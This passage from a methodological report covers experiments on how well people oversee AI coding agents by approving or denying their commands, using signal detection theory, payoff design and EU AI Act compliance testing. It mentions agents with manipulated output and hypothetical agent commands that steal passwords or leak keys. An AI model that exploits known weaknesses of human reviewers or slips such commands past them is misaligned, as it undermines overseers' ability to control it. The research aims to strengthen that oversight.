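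The next question asked those people to describe what had seemed wrong. Anyone who had answered "No" only had to write "N/A". The study paid €9 an hour, and the paper mentions no bonus for noticing a problem. Researchers on Prolific, the recruitment site, usually set a fixed payment based on the expected completion time, which was about 40 minutes here. If participants were paid this way, writing a description lowered their real hourly pay. Someone with a vague suspicion could save time by answering "No", though this would only be an incentive if they knew or guessed that a description came next.

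Participants also learned from the questionnaire that the agent's output had been manipulated, and were asked how serious this was. If they filled it in straight after each task, they knew what kind of study they were in after the first one, and had reason to be more suspicious in the second and third. The order is uncertain because the paper says in one place that the questions came after all the tasks, but lists them task by task in another.

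Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly described the problem. Every task contained a manipulation, so nobody knows how often people would have reported something unusual about an honest agent. If that rate were 1%, d' would be about 1.0. It would be 0.3 at a rate of 5%, and 0 at 8.6%.

In the group whose work was interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious, 25% noticed something. The alert could have produced this result by making people report more problems of every kind. With a d' of 0.3, detection could rise from 8.6% to 25% without any improvement in sensitivity if false reports rose from 5% to about 17%. The group sizes are also unclear, because the text gives 101, 103 and 99 participants for the three kinds of warning while the tables give 183, 60 and 60.

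The 2.7% is easier to interpret because people can rarely describe a specific manipulation by guessing. At least that share noticed and understood the problem, and others may have understood it but not bothered to explain. The 8.6% can't be converted into an estimate of ability.

Both this study and the one on dark patterns needed ordinary tasks mixed in with the manipulated ones. Adding them need not cost much. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 decisions, covering both unsafe and legitimate requests. It tested each of four approval screens with 20 people, for 240 decisions per screen. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one chronologically and the other organized around the consequences of the agent's actions. Comparing how often people approved unsafe requests and denied legitimate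 ones on each screen can show whether the second arrangement helps them recognize unsafe requests or only makes them deny more requests overall.

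## Choosing payoffs and threat frequency for a new study

Before choosing payoffs, a researcher has to decide what the detection rate should measure, because each aim needs a different design. The rate could measure ability (how well reviewers tell threats from safe actions when they try), typical behaviour (what reviewers do in a particular job) or the response to incentives (how much decisions change when the payoffs change).

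| | Ability | Typical behaviour | Response to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | High enough to make careful reading worthwhile, with neither mistake so costly that everyone gives the same answer | Those of the job, including deadlines and the trouble a denial causes | Two or more payoff matrices, assigned at random |
| Instructions | The threat frequency and the cost of each mistake | Only what reviewers would hear at work | The exact payoffs, with all else the same for every group |
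| Participants | People with the skills the job requires | People who do the job, on their own work if possible | Anyone who can recognise some of the threats |
| Main result | d' | H and F | Changes in c and d' |

The payoffs of a job can be hard to see from outside. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A laboratory study that gave the same employees plenty of time and no targets might measure their ability well,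 but it would be a poor guide to what they did at work.

A study of incentives needs a comparison group without the incentive, which can be hard to arrange. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants did not know about the £6 bonus. But the researchers told everyone that a good result would put them in a pool of "super-contributors", whom the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. Both groups therefore had an incentive to do well, and the experiment tested only the effect of adding money.

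### Whether to say that threats will appear

Participants in a study of ability should know that threats will appear and how often. Otherwise their guesses about the frequency affect the result. Suppose 20% of commands are threats, a miss costs 4 times as much as a false denial, and every participant has a d' of 1.5. A participant who knows the true frequency should catch 77% of threats. One who expects 50% of commands to be threats should catch 95%, and one who expects 0.1% should catch less than 0.2%.

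A warning would spoil a study of typical behaviour, because the study partly measures whether people look at the commands at all. In ordinary work, programmers aren't told that their agent will soon try to steal a password.

A researcher can still give unwarned participants the instructions a sensible employer would give, such as denying any command that could expose customer data. Participants then know which actions count as threats, but not that any are coming. The researcher can also test people without a warning, then warn them and test them again. The unwarned test has to come first because participants can't forget a warning. If detection rises sharply, many of the earlier misses probably came from not looking or not expecting threats. A separate group warned from the start would show how much of the rise comes from practice.

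### When a study can call people biased

Researchers often conclude that people who miss an AI's errors are biased or rely on it too much. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can support such a claim only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Their test is whether a hypothetical rational agent could have done so by updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule on everything shown on the screen and choosing the answer with the highest expected score. The agent needs to know how the researchers score each outcome, and either the probability that each item is a threat or enough information to calculate it.

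Suppose participants see whether a warning system flags each command, and know only that it classifies 80% of threats and 80% of safe commands correctly. A flagged command has an 80% chance of being a threat if half of all commands are threats, but only a 7.5% chance if 2% are. If approving a threat and denying a safe command carry the same penalty, participants should deny flagged commands at the higher threat frequency and approve them at the lower one. A researcher who never told them the frequency therefore cannot call either choice biased.

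Hullman and colleagues judge a decision by its expected score, not by how it turned out. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty and a command has a 60% chance of being a threat, denying the command is right even if it proves safe.

They applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, the task had a right answer, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision, seven in every condition and three in some. Another four reported too little detail to tell. The review covers older research in which people mostly received advice from an AI, so the share could differ for studies of agents. But Yan's study of a personal assistant, which told participants there were no right or wrong answers, would clearly fail the test.

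If a study passes, a participant can score less than the rational agent for four reasons:

- Prior loss: the participant expects the wrong threat frequency.
- Receiver loss: the participant doesn't take in the evidence, for instance by reading the name `npm run analyze` but not the script behind it.
- Updating loss: the participant draws too strong or too weak a conclusion from the evidence.
- Optimization loss: the participant judges the probability correctly but gives the wrong answer, perhaps because of a slip or a misunderstanding of the payoffs.

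Receiver loss usually lowers d', and prior loss moves the criterion. The other two losses can have either effect. Misunderstanding the task can increase all four losses.

To help separate them, the researcher can ask participants how many of the next 100 commands they expect to be threats, and how likely each command is to be one. At a cost ratio of 4, a reviewer should deny any command with more than a 20% chance of being a threat. Someone who puts the chance at 30% and approves the command anyway has recognised the danger, so better information on the screen would not have prevented the mistake.

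### Paying and judging by the same rule

Hullman and colleagues also recommend using the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate them. Only 7 of the 39 studies did so throughout, and 14 paid a flat amount, which rewards every answer equally. In a study with 2% threats that pays for each correct decision, a participant with a d' of 1.5 earns the most by detecting only 3% of the threats, but this is a poor result if the study evaluates people by their detection rate. If the researcher considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false denial, a miss should lose the participant 50 times as much money.

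The exception is a study that asks for probabilities and pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One such rule deducts the square of the error. Someone who thinks a command has a 30% chance of being a threat expects to lose 0.21 points by answering 30%, 0.25 by answering 50% and 0.30 by answering 0%. Once researchers have honest probabilities, they can apply any cost ratio to them and calculate how many threats the person would catch by acting on those beliefs. People don't always act on their beliefs, so this method is better for measuring ability than for measuring typical behaviour.

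To judge reviewers fairly, researchers should compare their scores with the best attainable score, which is often below 100%. If the screen shows `npm run analyze` but hides the script, even a rational agent can't tell whether the command is dangerous. Approving it may then be the best decision, so researchers should not treat the approval as a flaw in the reviewer.

### Reviewers who don't know the costs

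Real reviewers rarely know the threat frequency, and nobody gives them a payoff matrix. A study that gives participants both might therefore seem less realistic than one that gives them neither.

Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving out this information does not give participants the goals people have at work. A programmer reads a command carefully to protect a project, but a participant in a test environment has no project to protect. Without stated payoffs, participants have to guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ. The results then reflect those differences as well as differences in ability.

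This reply is convincing for paid testers, but less so for programmers reviewing commands on their own projects, who have their own stakes and expectations. If they wrongly believe that their agent never does anything dangerous, a study of typical behaviour should measure the effect of that belief, not correct it. Hullman and colleagues don't object to such studies if the conclusions are modest. Researchers can report how many threats people caught, and a randomized experiment can show that one approval screen leads to more denials than another, but neither can show that people decided badly given what they knew.

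Researchers can also combine the approaches by asking working reviewers how they weigh the two mistakes, then using the answers to set payoffs for participants in a controlled study. Employers could also tell reviewers more; the EDPS suggests that training might direct overseers' attention to whichever mistake does more harm, such as a missed cancer in breast screening.

### Estimating a realistic cost ratio

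A miss costs whatever it takes to repair the damage, plus the value of anything that can't be repaired. A false denial mostly causes delay. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and a false denial wastes two minutes while the agent finds another way to do its task, the false denial costs $2. The table gives cost ratios for some invented threats.

| Approved threat | Cost of the miss | Cost ratio |
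|---|---|---|
| Deletes a week's work, with a backup from the night before | 5 hours to restore files and redo work: $300 | 150 |
| Deletes a week's work, with no backup | 40 hours to redo it: $2,400 | 1,200 |
| Sends out the key to a cloud account | $200 to replace the key, plus a 1% chance of losing $100,000: $1,200 | 600 |

The cost ratio depends heavily on whether a mistake can be reversed. A nightly backup divides the ratio for the deleted work by 8. Denials can be hard to reverse too. If a false denial stops an overnight agent until morning, the delay might cost $100 instead of $2, which would reduce the cost ratio for the stolen key from 600 to 12.

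For a job with several kinds of threat, a researcher can estimate the cost of a miss by averaging across the kinds, giving more weight to the more common ones. The result will be rough. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 whose best criterion is at the midpoint, getting the cost ratio wrong by a factor of 2 changes the detection rate at the best criterion from 77% to either 61% or 89%. A paper should therefore give a range for the cost ratio and explain where it came from. Kaur and colleagues found that researchers rarely explain even the size of a bonus.

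The table gives the organisation's losses, but predicting what reviewers will do requires knowing the consequences they face themselves, such as a missed deadline or a reprimand after a leak.

### Matching the criterion at a higher threat frequency

Suppose one command in 1,000 is a threat in the job, and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false denial. By the formula for β, these almost cancel out, so β is close to 1 and the best criterion is at the midpoint. A study could hardly use such rare threats, because each participant would have to review 20,000 commands to see 20 of them. But a higher threat frequency with a lower cost ratio can give the same β:

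Study's cost ratio = job's cost ratio × (safe commands per threat in the study) ÷ (safe commands per threat in the job)

If 20% of the study's commands are threats, it has 4 safe commands per threat and the job has 999, so the study's cost ratio should be 1,000 × 4/999, or about 4. The table shows other combinations with the same β, and the time a participant would need to see 20 threats at 20 seconds per command.

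| Threat frequency | Cost ratio | Commands per 20 threats | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 111 hours |
| 2% | 49 | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 5% | 19 | 400 | 2.2 hours |
| 20% | 4 | 100 | 33 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 13 minutes |

The best criterion depends only on β and d', so the match works for reviewers of any ability. A rational reviewer with a d' of 1.5 would catch 77% of threats and deny 23% of safe commands in every row.

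Real reviewers would not, because they respond more strongly to frequencies than to costs. If they adjusted as Zheng's participants did, they would catch about 64% of threats in the study with 20% threats and about 12% on the job. These predictions are rough, but the gap is large enough to matter. No sensible payoffs would close it, because by the same calculation false denials in the study would have to cost about 250 times as much as misses.

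The match also doesn't reproduce what it is like to review commands when threats are rare. Participants who meet a threat every five commands get regular practice and have good reason to expect another soon. A reviewer in the job may approve safe commands for days and get used to clicking. Yet the incentive to read is similar in both, if a false denial costs the same amount of money. Compared with approving or denying everything unread, perfect reading avoids an average loss per command equal to 1 false denial in the job and 0.8 in the study. If people read much less carefully in the job, the likely reasons are boredom, habit and the expectation that nothing is wrong.

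The matched study can therefore estimate d', but predicting the detection rate on the job requires long sessions with few threats. It also requires many participants, because each one sees so few threats.

Researchers can also measure the effect of frequency directly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell, in images. The researchers randomly assigned people to blocks in which either 10% or 90% of the images showed a blast. Both groups also did blocks at 50%, which provided a common baseline. Nobody got feedback during the main part of the experiment. An oversight study could give everyone a block with 20% threats, then continue at 20% for half the participants and drop to 2% for the rest.

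### Limits on stakes

Researchers can't fine a participant $2,400 for approving the wrong command, so a study has to scale down its payoffs while keeping their ratio. If the payoffs are too small, though, reading the commands is no longer worth the participant's effort.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a study before running it, partly to check that participants can earn more by using the information on the screen. Suppose a study has 100 commands, 2 of them threats, and pays 10 cents for each correct decision. Approving everything gives 98 correct decisions. A participant with a d' of 1.5 who reads every command and uses the best criterion averages 98.02, which earns about a quarter of a cent more. If payment has no effect in such a study, the likely reason is that participants could earn almost nothing extra by reading the commands.

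The matched study with 20% threats does better. If a miss costs 40 cents and a false denial costs 10 cents, approving everything and denying everything both lose an average of 8 cents per command. Reading each command perfectly would save those 8 cents, but 20 seconds of reading costs slightly more than that for someone whose time is worth $15 an hour. Doubling the fines to 80 and 20 cents makes reading worthwhile for people who read well.

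Participants could start with a $20 bonus and lose money for each mistake. Over 100 commands, a participant with a d' of 1.5 and the best criterion would keep $12.75 on average. One with a d' of 0.5 would keep about $7, and someone who answered without reading would keep about $4. The bonus should come on top of a fair wage, since participants with less skill spend the same time on the study. It also needs to cover participants' likely losses, because if it runs out halfway through, further mistakes cost them nothing.

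Keeping the job's real threat frequency and cost ratio would be much harsher on participants. If a false denial cost 20 cents, a miss would cost $200. In a session of 1,000 commands with one threat, a participant with a d' of 1.5 and the best criterion would lose about $45 to false denials and have a 23% chance of losing another $200 by missing the threat.

Points avoid these problems, since a player can lose 1,000 points without harm. Almost a third of the recorded runs in the scalex.dev game ended below zero, which would have left players in debt if the points had been dollars. Hullman and colleagues recommend giving participants a scoring rule even when the score doesn't affect their pay, so that everyone has the same goal. But the researcher can't know how much a point is worth to each player, or whether anyone would spend 20 seconds reading a script to save four points. Points can therefore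 set the cost ratio but not the size of the stakes. A study of ability can use points if participants care about doing well, but a study of how payment affects effort needs to use real money.

### Testing compliance with the EU AI Act

Regulators may soon face the same choices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some areas of medicine. A coding agent is not high-risk under the Act just because it runs commands, but studies of its oversight face the same measurement problems.

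The requirement does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

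The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management. A system that meets such a standard counts as complying with the corresponding rules, so a future standard on human oversight could largely determine how companies test that oversight.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have heard about their tendency to trust AI too much. Checklists are cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers catch nothing. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers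 recorded which errors the overseers detected and overrode. Experiments cost more and require expertise in studying people, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist results are unclear.

They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. Signal detection theory shows how easy this would be, because the company could justify any criterion by choosing a suitable cost ratio. Regulators would therefore need to set the cost ratio, or limits on both error rates, before the test. A required detection rate is not enough, because a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 could meet a 90% requirement while denying 41% of safe actions, and someone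 who denied 90% of all actions at random could meet it too. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that the most demanding form of oversight should reduce risks including those that human intervention introduces.

Regulators would also have to choose whether to test overseers' ability or their typical behaviour. Much of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, such as detecting anomalies and overriding the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly proposes checking whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. But under Article 14, oversight is also meant to prevent or minimise risks, which depends on what overseers do in their ordinary work. A company's staff could pass a test of ability when they are warned, well paid and rested, yet miss most errors in their ordinary work.

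Workplace records are not enough to measure typical behaviour. According to an audit cited by the EDPS, Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code, this figure could mean that people rarely checked the system or that it was usually right.

Planting errors in overseers' real work would be more informative. Airport security staff already use Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS presents it as a way to keep overseers alert, but it can also measure detection under the job's real workload and pay. The screeners' responses to ordinary bags would supply the false-denial rate. Planting errors is harder where people disagree about what counts as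 one. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

Planting threats to measure detection also makes threats more common in reviewers' work. If one command in 1,000 is a real threat and an employer adds a planted threat for every 50 commands, reviewers will see a threat about once in 50 commands. This will probably make them more willing to deny commands, so they will catch more of the real threats too. If a company planted threats only during an audit, its detection rate would probably fall afterwards, so a regulator would need the company to keep planting them for as long as the regulator relied on the audit result.

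## Running, analysing and reporting the experiment

To find out whether payoffs change reviewers' criterion, their effort or neither, a researcher can randomly assign reviewers to cost ratios of 1, 4 and 16. Each reviewer sees 100 commands, 20 of them threats, and approves or denies each one before giving the probability that it is a threat. If all reviewers have a d' of 1.5 and use the best criterion for their cost ratio, the three groups will have very different detection rates.

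| Cost ratio | Loss for a miss | Loss for a false denial | Best criterion (c) | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $0.80 | 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 16 | $3.20 | $0.20 | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |

### The session

Reviewers get a fair wage and a $40 bonus, minus deductions for mistakes. Half of each reviewer's decisions count towards the bonus (10 on threats and 40 on safe commands), and nobody knows in advance which. The other half count towards a separate prize for accurate probability estimates.

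These amounts keep the incentive to read as similar as possible across the groups. At a cost ratio of 1, a reviewer has $8 at stake on the threats and $32 on the safe commands. At a ratio of 16, the reviewer has $32 at stake on the threats and $8 on the safe commands. If the threat and safe curves have equal width, a reviewer of any given ability gains the same amount by reading in both groups, and only the best criterion differs. In the middle group, the reviewer has $8 at stake on each type of command. A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 can save $4.37 by reading in that group, compared with $1.94 in the other two, so the cleanest comparison is between ratios of 1 and 16. The bonus is large enough to cover the losses of a reviewer who gets everything wrong.

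A new command appears every 30 seconds, however quickly the reviewer answers, so reviewers can't finish the 50-minute session early by skipping the reading.

The instructions state the threat frequency, which actions count as threats and what each mistake costs. Reviewers then take a short comprehension check, with questions such as how much they lose by approving a threat. Those who answer wrongly reread the instructions and try again. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues similarly told participants what share of the statements were true and tested their understanding of the payment rule. They also gave participants five paid practice statements, which they left out of the analysis.

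Participants could practise on 20 commands, four of them threats, with feedback after each. The main session gives no feedback because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, even a rational participant who learns the right answer after each decision will update their beliefs about the evidence. Early and late answers would then be based on different knowledge.

Reviewers decide first and give the probability on the next screen. Having to give a probability may still make them read later commands more carefully. A researcher could check this by leaving out the probability question for a random fifth of the reviewers.

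### Paying for honest probabilities

A rule that deducts money for squared error rewards honesty only in people who don't mind risk. Holt (2026) notes in *Belief elicitation and learning* that a risk-averse person can remove the risk by giving both outcomes equal probability. Someone who reports 50% loses the same amount whether or not the command is a threat.

Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) avoids this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. In the version for probabilities, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the reviewer wins if the squared error is smaller. Someone who reports a probability q therefore wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the command is a threat, and 1 − q² if it is safe. If the reviewer's real belief is r, the overall chance of winning is:

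1 − r(1 − r) − (q − r)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals r. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize therefore does best to report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. But a slightly dishonest report lowers that chance very little. A reviewer who believes a command has an 80% chance of being a threat wins 84% of the time by reporting 80% and 83% of the time by reporting 70%.

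Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining this rule in detail made people less honest. They told students the probability that a red urn would be selected and asked them to report it back. When the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible answer, 41.5% of the reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when students learned only that accurate reports gave them the best chance of the prize. The additional wrong reports were mostly shifted towards 50%. Some students seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the shift towards 50%.

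In the approval study, most commands are safe and most honest probabilities are low, so this bias would make reviewers appear more worried than they are. The instructions should therefore explain that honest answers give the best chance of the prize, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students in the less detailed version of Danz's experiment asked for it. The instructions must still state the costs of misses and false denials in full.

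Asking for probabilities without paying for them is also defensible. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon report that two incentive-compatible methods, including the binarized rule, required significantly more mental effort than simply asking.

### Keeping the two payments apart

If both answers to the same command earn money, a reviewer can use one to hedge against a loss on the other. Suppose a reviewer at a cost ratio of 16 approves a command that they think has a 5% chance of being a threat. If it is a threat, they lose $3.20, but reporting 15% instead of 5% raises their chance of the prize from 10% to 28%. Their overall chance of the prize falls by only one percentage point. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent,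 but that many people hedged when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive was strong.

Paying for either the decision or the reported probability on a command, but never both, removes the opportunity to hedge one against the other. At the end of the session, the computer randomly selects 50 commands for which the decision counts. It then picks one of the other 50 and uses the probability reported for that command to determine whether the reviewer wins $10.

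A similar problem can arise between decisions about different commands. Ohio State University gives the example of someone who dislikes risk but chooses a risky stock over a safe bond every time, because a collection of stocks may be fairly safe. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove that if researchers assume only that people never choose a clearly worse gamble, paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only method that makes honest choices optimal. Paying for every problem requires a further assumption that rules out some of these interactions.

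With 100 commands, the strict solution of paying for a single decision would make each decision almost worthless. To match the incentive from paying for 50 decisions, the penalty for a miss would have to rise from $3.20 to $160. Paying for 50 is a reasonable compromise because each loss is small.

A researcher could also use a single payment by having the computer make the decision from the reviewer's stated probability. At a cost ratio of 4, the computer would deny any command that the reviewer thought had more than a 20% chance of being a threat, and the reviewer would be paid according to the outcome. Hullman and colleagues show that this construction turns any decision rule into a proper scoring rule. Agarwal and colleagues likewise treated any probability above 50% as a judgement that the statement was true. They paid 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance of winning $20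 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities. But a study that derives decisions from probabilities can't identify reviewers who recognise a threat and approve the command anyway.

### Telling the possible results apart

If reviewers respond to payoffs as weakly as Zheng's participants did, detection will rise from 52% at a cost ratio of 1 to 75% at a ratio of 16. More careful reading could also produce this rise. The table compares the two groups under four assumptions.

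| Effect of the payoffs | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion moves all the way | 43% → 95% | 5% → 57% | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0.92 → −0.92 |
| Criterion moves as in Zheng's experiment | 52% → 75% | 7% → 20% | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0.69 → 0.08 |
| Reviewers read more carefully | 52% → 75% | 7% → 2% | 1.50 → 2.73 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| None | 52% → 52% | 7% → 7% | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

The detection rates in the second and third rows are identical, so only the false-denial rate can tell those two results apart.

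If the detection and false-denial rates both rise under larger penalties while d' stays the same, the penalties have changed the reviewers' criterion without making them better at reviewing. The researcher can then say that a detection rate measured at one cost ratio doesn't apply at another, and can use the ROC curve to predict how many false denials a higher detection rate would bring.

A higher d' and longer reading times would mean that the larger penalty for a miss had increased effort. Studies with small penalties may then underestimate what the same people can do. Because reading was worth the same in both groups, this result would also suggest that people respond to the size of the largest penalty, not just to what reading saves them.

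If nothing changes, payoffs of this size probably don't explain differences between published detection rates. That conclusion requires evidence that reviewers understood the costs and an interval for the change in c that excludes the shift of about 0.6 in the second row. It would not apply to consequences the study can't reproduce, such as losing a job.

The reported probabilities provide a separate check. If payoffs move only the criterion, reviewers in all three groups will give similar probabilities but start denying at different thresholds, ideally 50%, 20% and 6%. If reviewers facing a $3.20 penalty report higher probabilities for safe commands and threats alike, the penalty has changed what they believe, or at least what they report. More careful reading would raise the probabilities for threats and lower them for safe commands.

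Varying the payoffs in the approval task itself is more direct than separately measuring each person's attitude to risk. Healy warns in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that a preference measured in one context often reveals almost nothing about behaviour in another.

### How many reviewers the study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewers in each group is approximately:

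15.7 × variance ÷ (difference)²

The variance comes from differences between reviewers and from noise in each reviewer's estimate. Suppose that d' and c each vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5, a guess that a pilot study should replace. With 20 threats and 80 safe commands, the standard error for one reviewer is about 0.35 for d' and 0.17 for c. The total variance is then 0.5² + 0.35² = 0.37 for d' and 0.5² + 0.17² = 0.28 for c.

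| Difference to detect | Size | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| c between ratios of 1 and 16 | 0.62 | 12 |
| c between ratios of 1 and 4 | 0.31 | 46 |
| d' between any two groups | 0.5 | 24 |
| d' between any two groups | 0.3 | 65 |

The first two sizes are the shifts expected from Zheng's results. A dozen reviewers per group could be enough to show that payoffs move the criterion, but showing that d' has changed little requires more reviewers. With 65 per group, or 195 in all, the 95% interval for a difference in d' extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate. Bonuses and prizes would cost roughly $8,500.

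Longer sessions don't help much. Giving each reviewer 200 commands would lower the required sample from 65 to 54 reviewers per group, because it reduces the noise in each reviewer's estimate but not the differences between reviewers. Under these assumptions, if no true difference in d' existed, an analysis that treated 6,500 decisions by 65 people as independent would still find a "significant" one about 26% of the time.

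Commands also vary in difficulty, as the miss rates in the scalex.dev game showed. If z(H) varies between threats with a standard deviation of 0.5, a study that shows every reviewer the same 20 threats can estimate the detection rate for threats of that kind only to within about 8 percentage points, however many reviewers it has. Drawing each reviewer's threats from a pool of 100 reduces this margin to about 4 points. Comparisons between groups are less affected, because every group sees both easy and hard threats. The analysis should allow for both sources of variation, either with a hierarchical model or by clustering the standard errors by reviewer and command, as Agarwal and colleagues did by participant and statement.

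Testing every reviewer at more than one cost ratio would require far fewer reviewers. If each judged 100 commands at a ratio of 1 and 100 at a ratio of 16, about 21 reviewers could be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 in d', because each person would serve as their own comparison. However, habits from the first set of rules may carry over to the second. Agarwal and colleagues tested all five of their designs on each participant in random order, so they could check their results using only the first design each person saw.

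Anthropic's tester study used one threat in each of 1,053 sessions and estimated a detection rate of 13.6% to within about 2 points. A group of 65 reviewers who see 20 threats each would give a margin of about 6 points, because there are far fewer people. But a design with one threat per session can't measure an individual's sensitivity, and it makes experiments on payoffs require many sessions. Detecting a rise from 13.6% to 20% would take about 530 sessions per group, so Anthropic's entire sample would have been just large enough to compare two payoff schemes.

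### Adding threat frequency

Adding threat frequency as a second factor would show whether reviewers respond to costs the same way when threats are rare. The researcher could run all three cost ratios at 20% threats and again at a lower frequency, for six groups in total. The next table gives the number of reviewers needed to detect a difference of 0.3 in d', assuming 100 commands per reviewer, a cost ratio of 4 and the weak response to payoffs seen in Zheng's experiment.

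| Threat frequency | Threats per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 65 |
| 5% | 5 | About 115 |
| 2% | 2 | About 255 |

Adding three groups at 2% would therefore raise the total from 195 reviewers to about 960. Keeping 20 threats per reviewer instead would require each reviewer to judge 1,000 commands, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Measuring the effect of frequency on the criterion takes far fewer people. The criterion, c, should rise by about 1.25 when threats fall from 20% to 2% of commands, and even 10 reviewers per group should be enough to detect that. A sensible compromise is to use small groups to measure the criterion at 2%, and to estimate d' at 20%.

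Rare threats also weaken the incentive to read. When a miss costs four times as much as a false denial, perfect reading saves a reviewer a tenth as much at 2% threats as at 20%. If d' falls when threats are rare, the cause could therefore be the smaller reward for reading rather than the rarity itself. Restoring the incentive would mean charging $8 for a miss and $2 for a false denial. A reviewer who got everything wrong would then lose $106, far more than the $40 bonus.

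### Common failures and their signs

Reviewers who deny everything are easy to find and usually have very short reading times, but whether they have ignored the task depends on their payoff group. At a cost ratio of 1, denying everything loses $32. At a ratio of 16, it loses only $8, which is less than the $9.65 that a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 would lose by responding to the payoffs as weakly as Zheng's participants did. Excluding these reviewers from the ratio-16 group would therefore remove a sensible response to the payoffs.

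Excluding participants can also bias a result. In a graph of how misses changed during the game, scalex.dev left out players who had blocked everything, but doesn't mention leaving out the 7% who approved everything. Removing only the first group raises the miss rate. The main analysis should include everyone the researcher assigned to a group, and a second analysis can apply exclusion rules fixed in advance. The researcher should also report how many people in each group left or failed the comprehension check, because a difference may mean that one set of payoffs was harder to understand. In Agarwal and colleagues' two-stage experiment, 97.7% of participants completed the first stage and 95.8% the second.

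Answers leak when participants talk to each other. Within hours of the game's launch, players on Hacker News were naming commands and arguing about the verdicts. In an experiment, the signs of a leak would be a d' that rises during recruitment, especially on commands that people have discussed, and correct answers given too quickly for anyone to have read the script. Researchers can limit leaks by using a large pool of commands and withholding the correct answers until recruitment ends. They can also prevent invented results, like those that players sent straight to the game's server, by calculating scores and times themselves.

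Reviewers may also ask a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys from around the time of their 2024 experiment in which fewer than 10% of workers on their recruitment site said they often used AI there. The share could be much higher now. Unusually high sensitivity, frequent switches to another window and answers that closely match a particular model's are warning signs. Testing people in person is the surest way to prevent this.

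Researchers can find disputed labels by checking where the best reviewers disagree with the answer key. If people who do well on the other commands approve a supposed threat more often than people who do badly, the label is probably wrong. On Hacker News, one player called `git reset --soft HEAD~1` destructive because it rewrites a project's history, while another replied that the change is local and reversible. The game labelled it safe. Even in a professionally labelled database, Agarwal and colleagues disagreed with the labels on three of the 50 statements they reviewed and could not settle another three. Several experts should label every command independently before the study begins.

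Changing the scoring midway suddenly shifts the false-denial rate on the day of the change. The game's creator made changes like this while people were playing, which is normal for a game but would ruin an experiment. A pilot can catch most of the problems that would prompt a change. If a change is still unavoidable, the researcher should record which rules applied to each decision and analyse the two periods separately.

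### A reporting standard

Kaur and colleagues' template for incentive schemes comes with a public repository where researchers can share their schemes. An oversight study also has to report how people performed under the scheme. The right-hand column of this table gives invented results for 65 reviewers at a cost ratio of 4.

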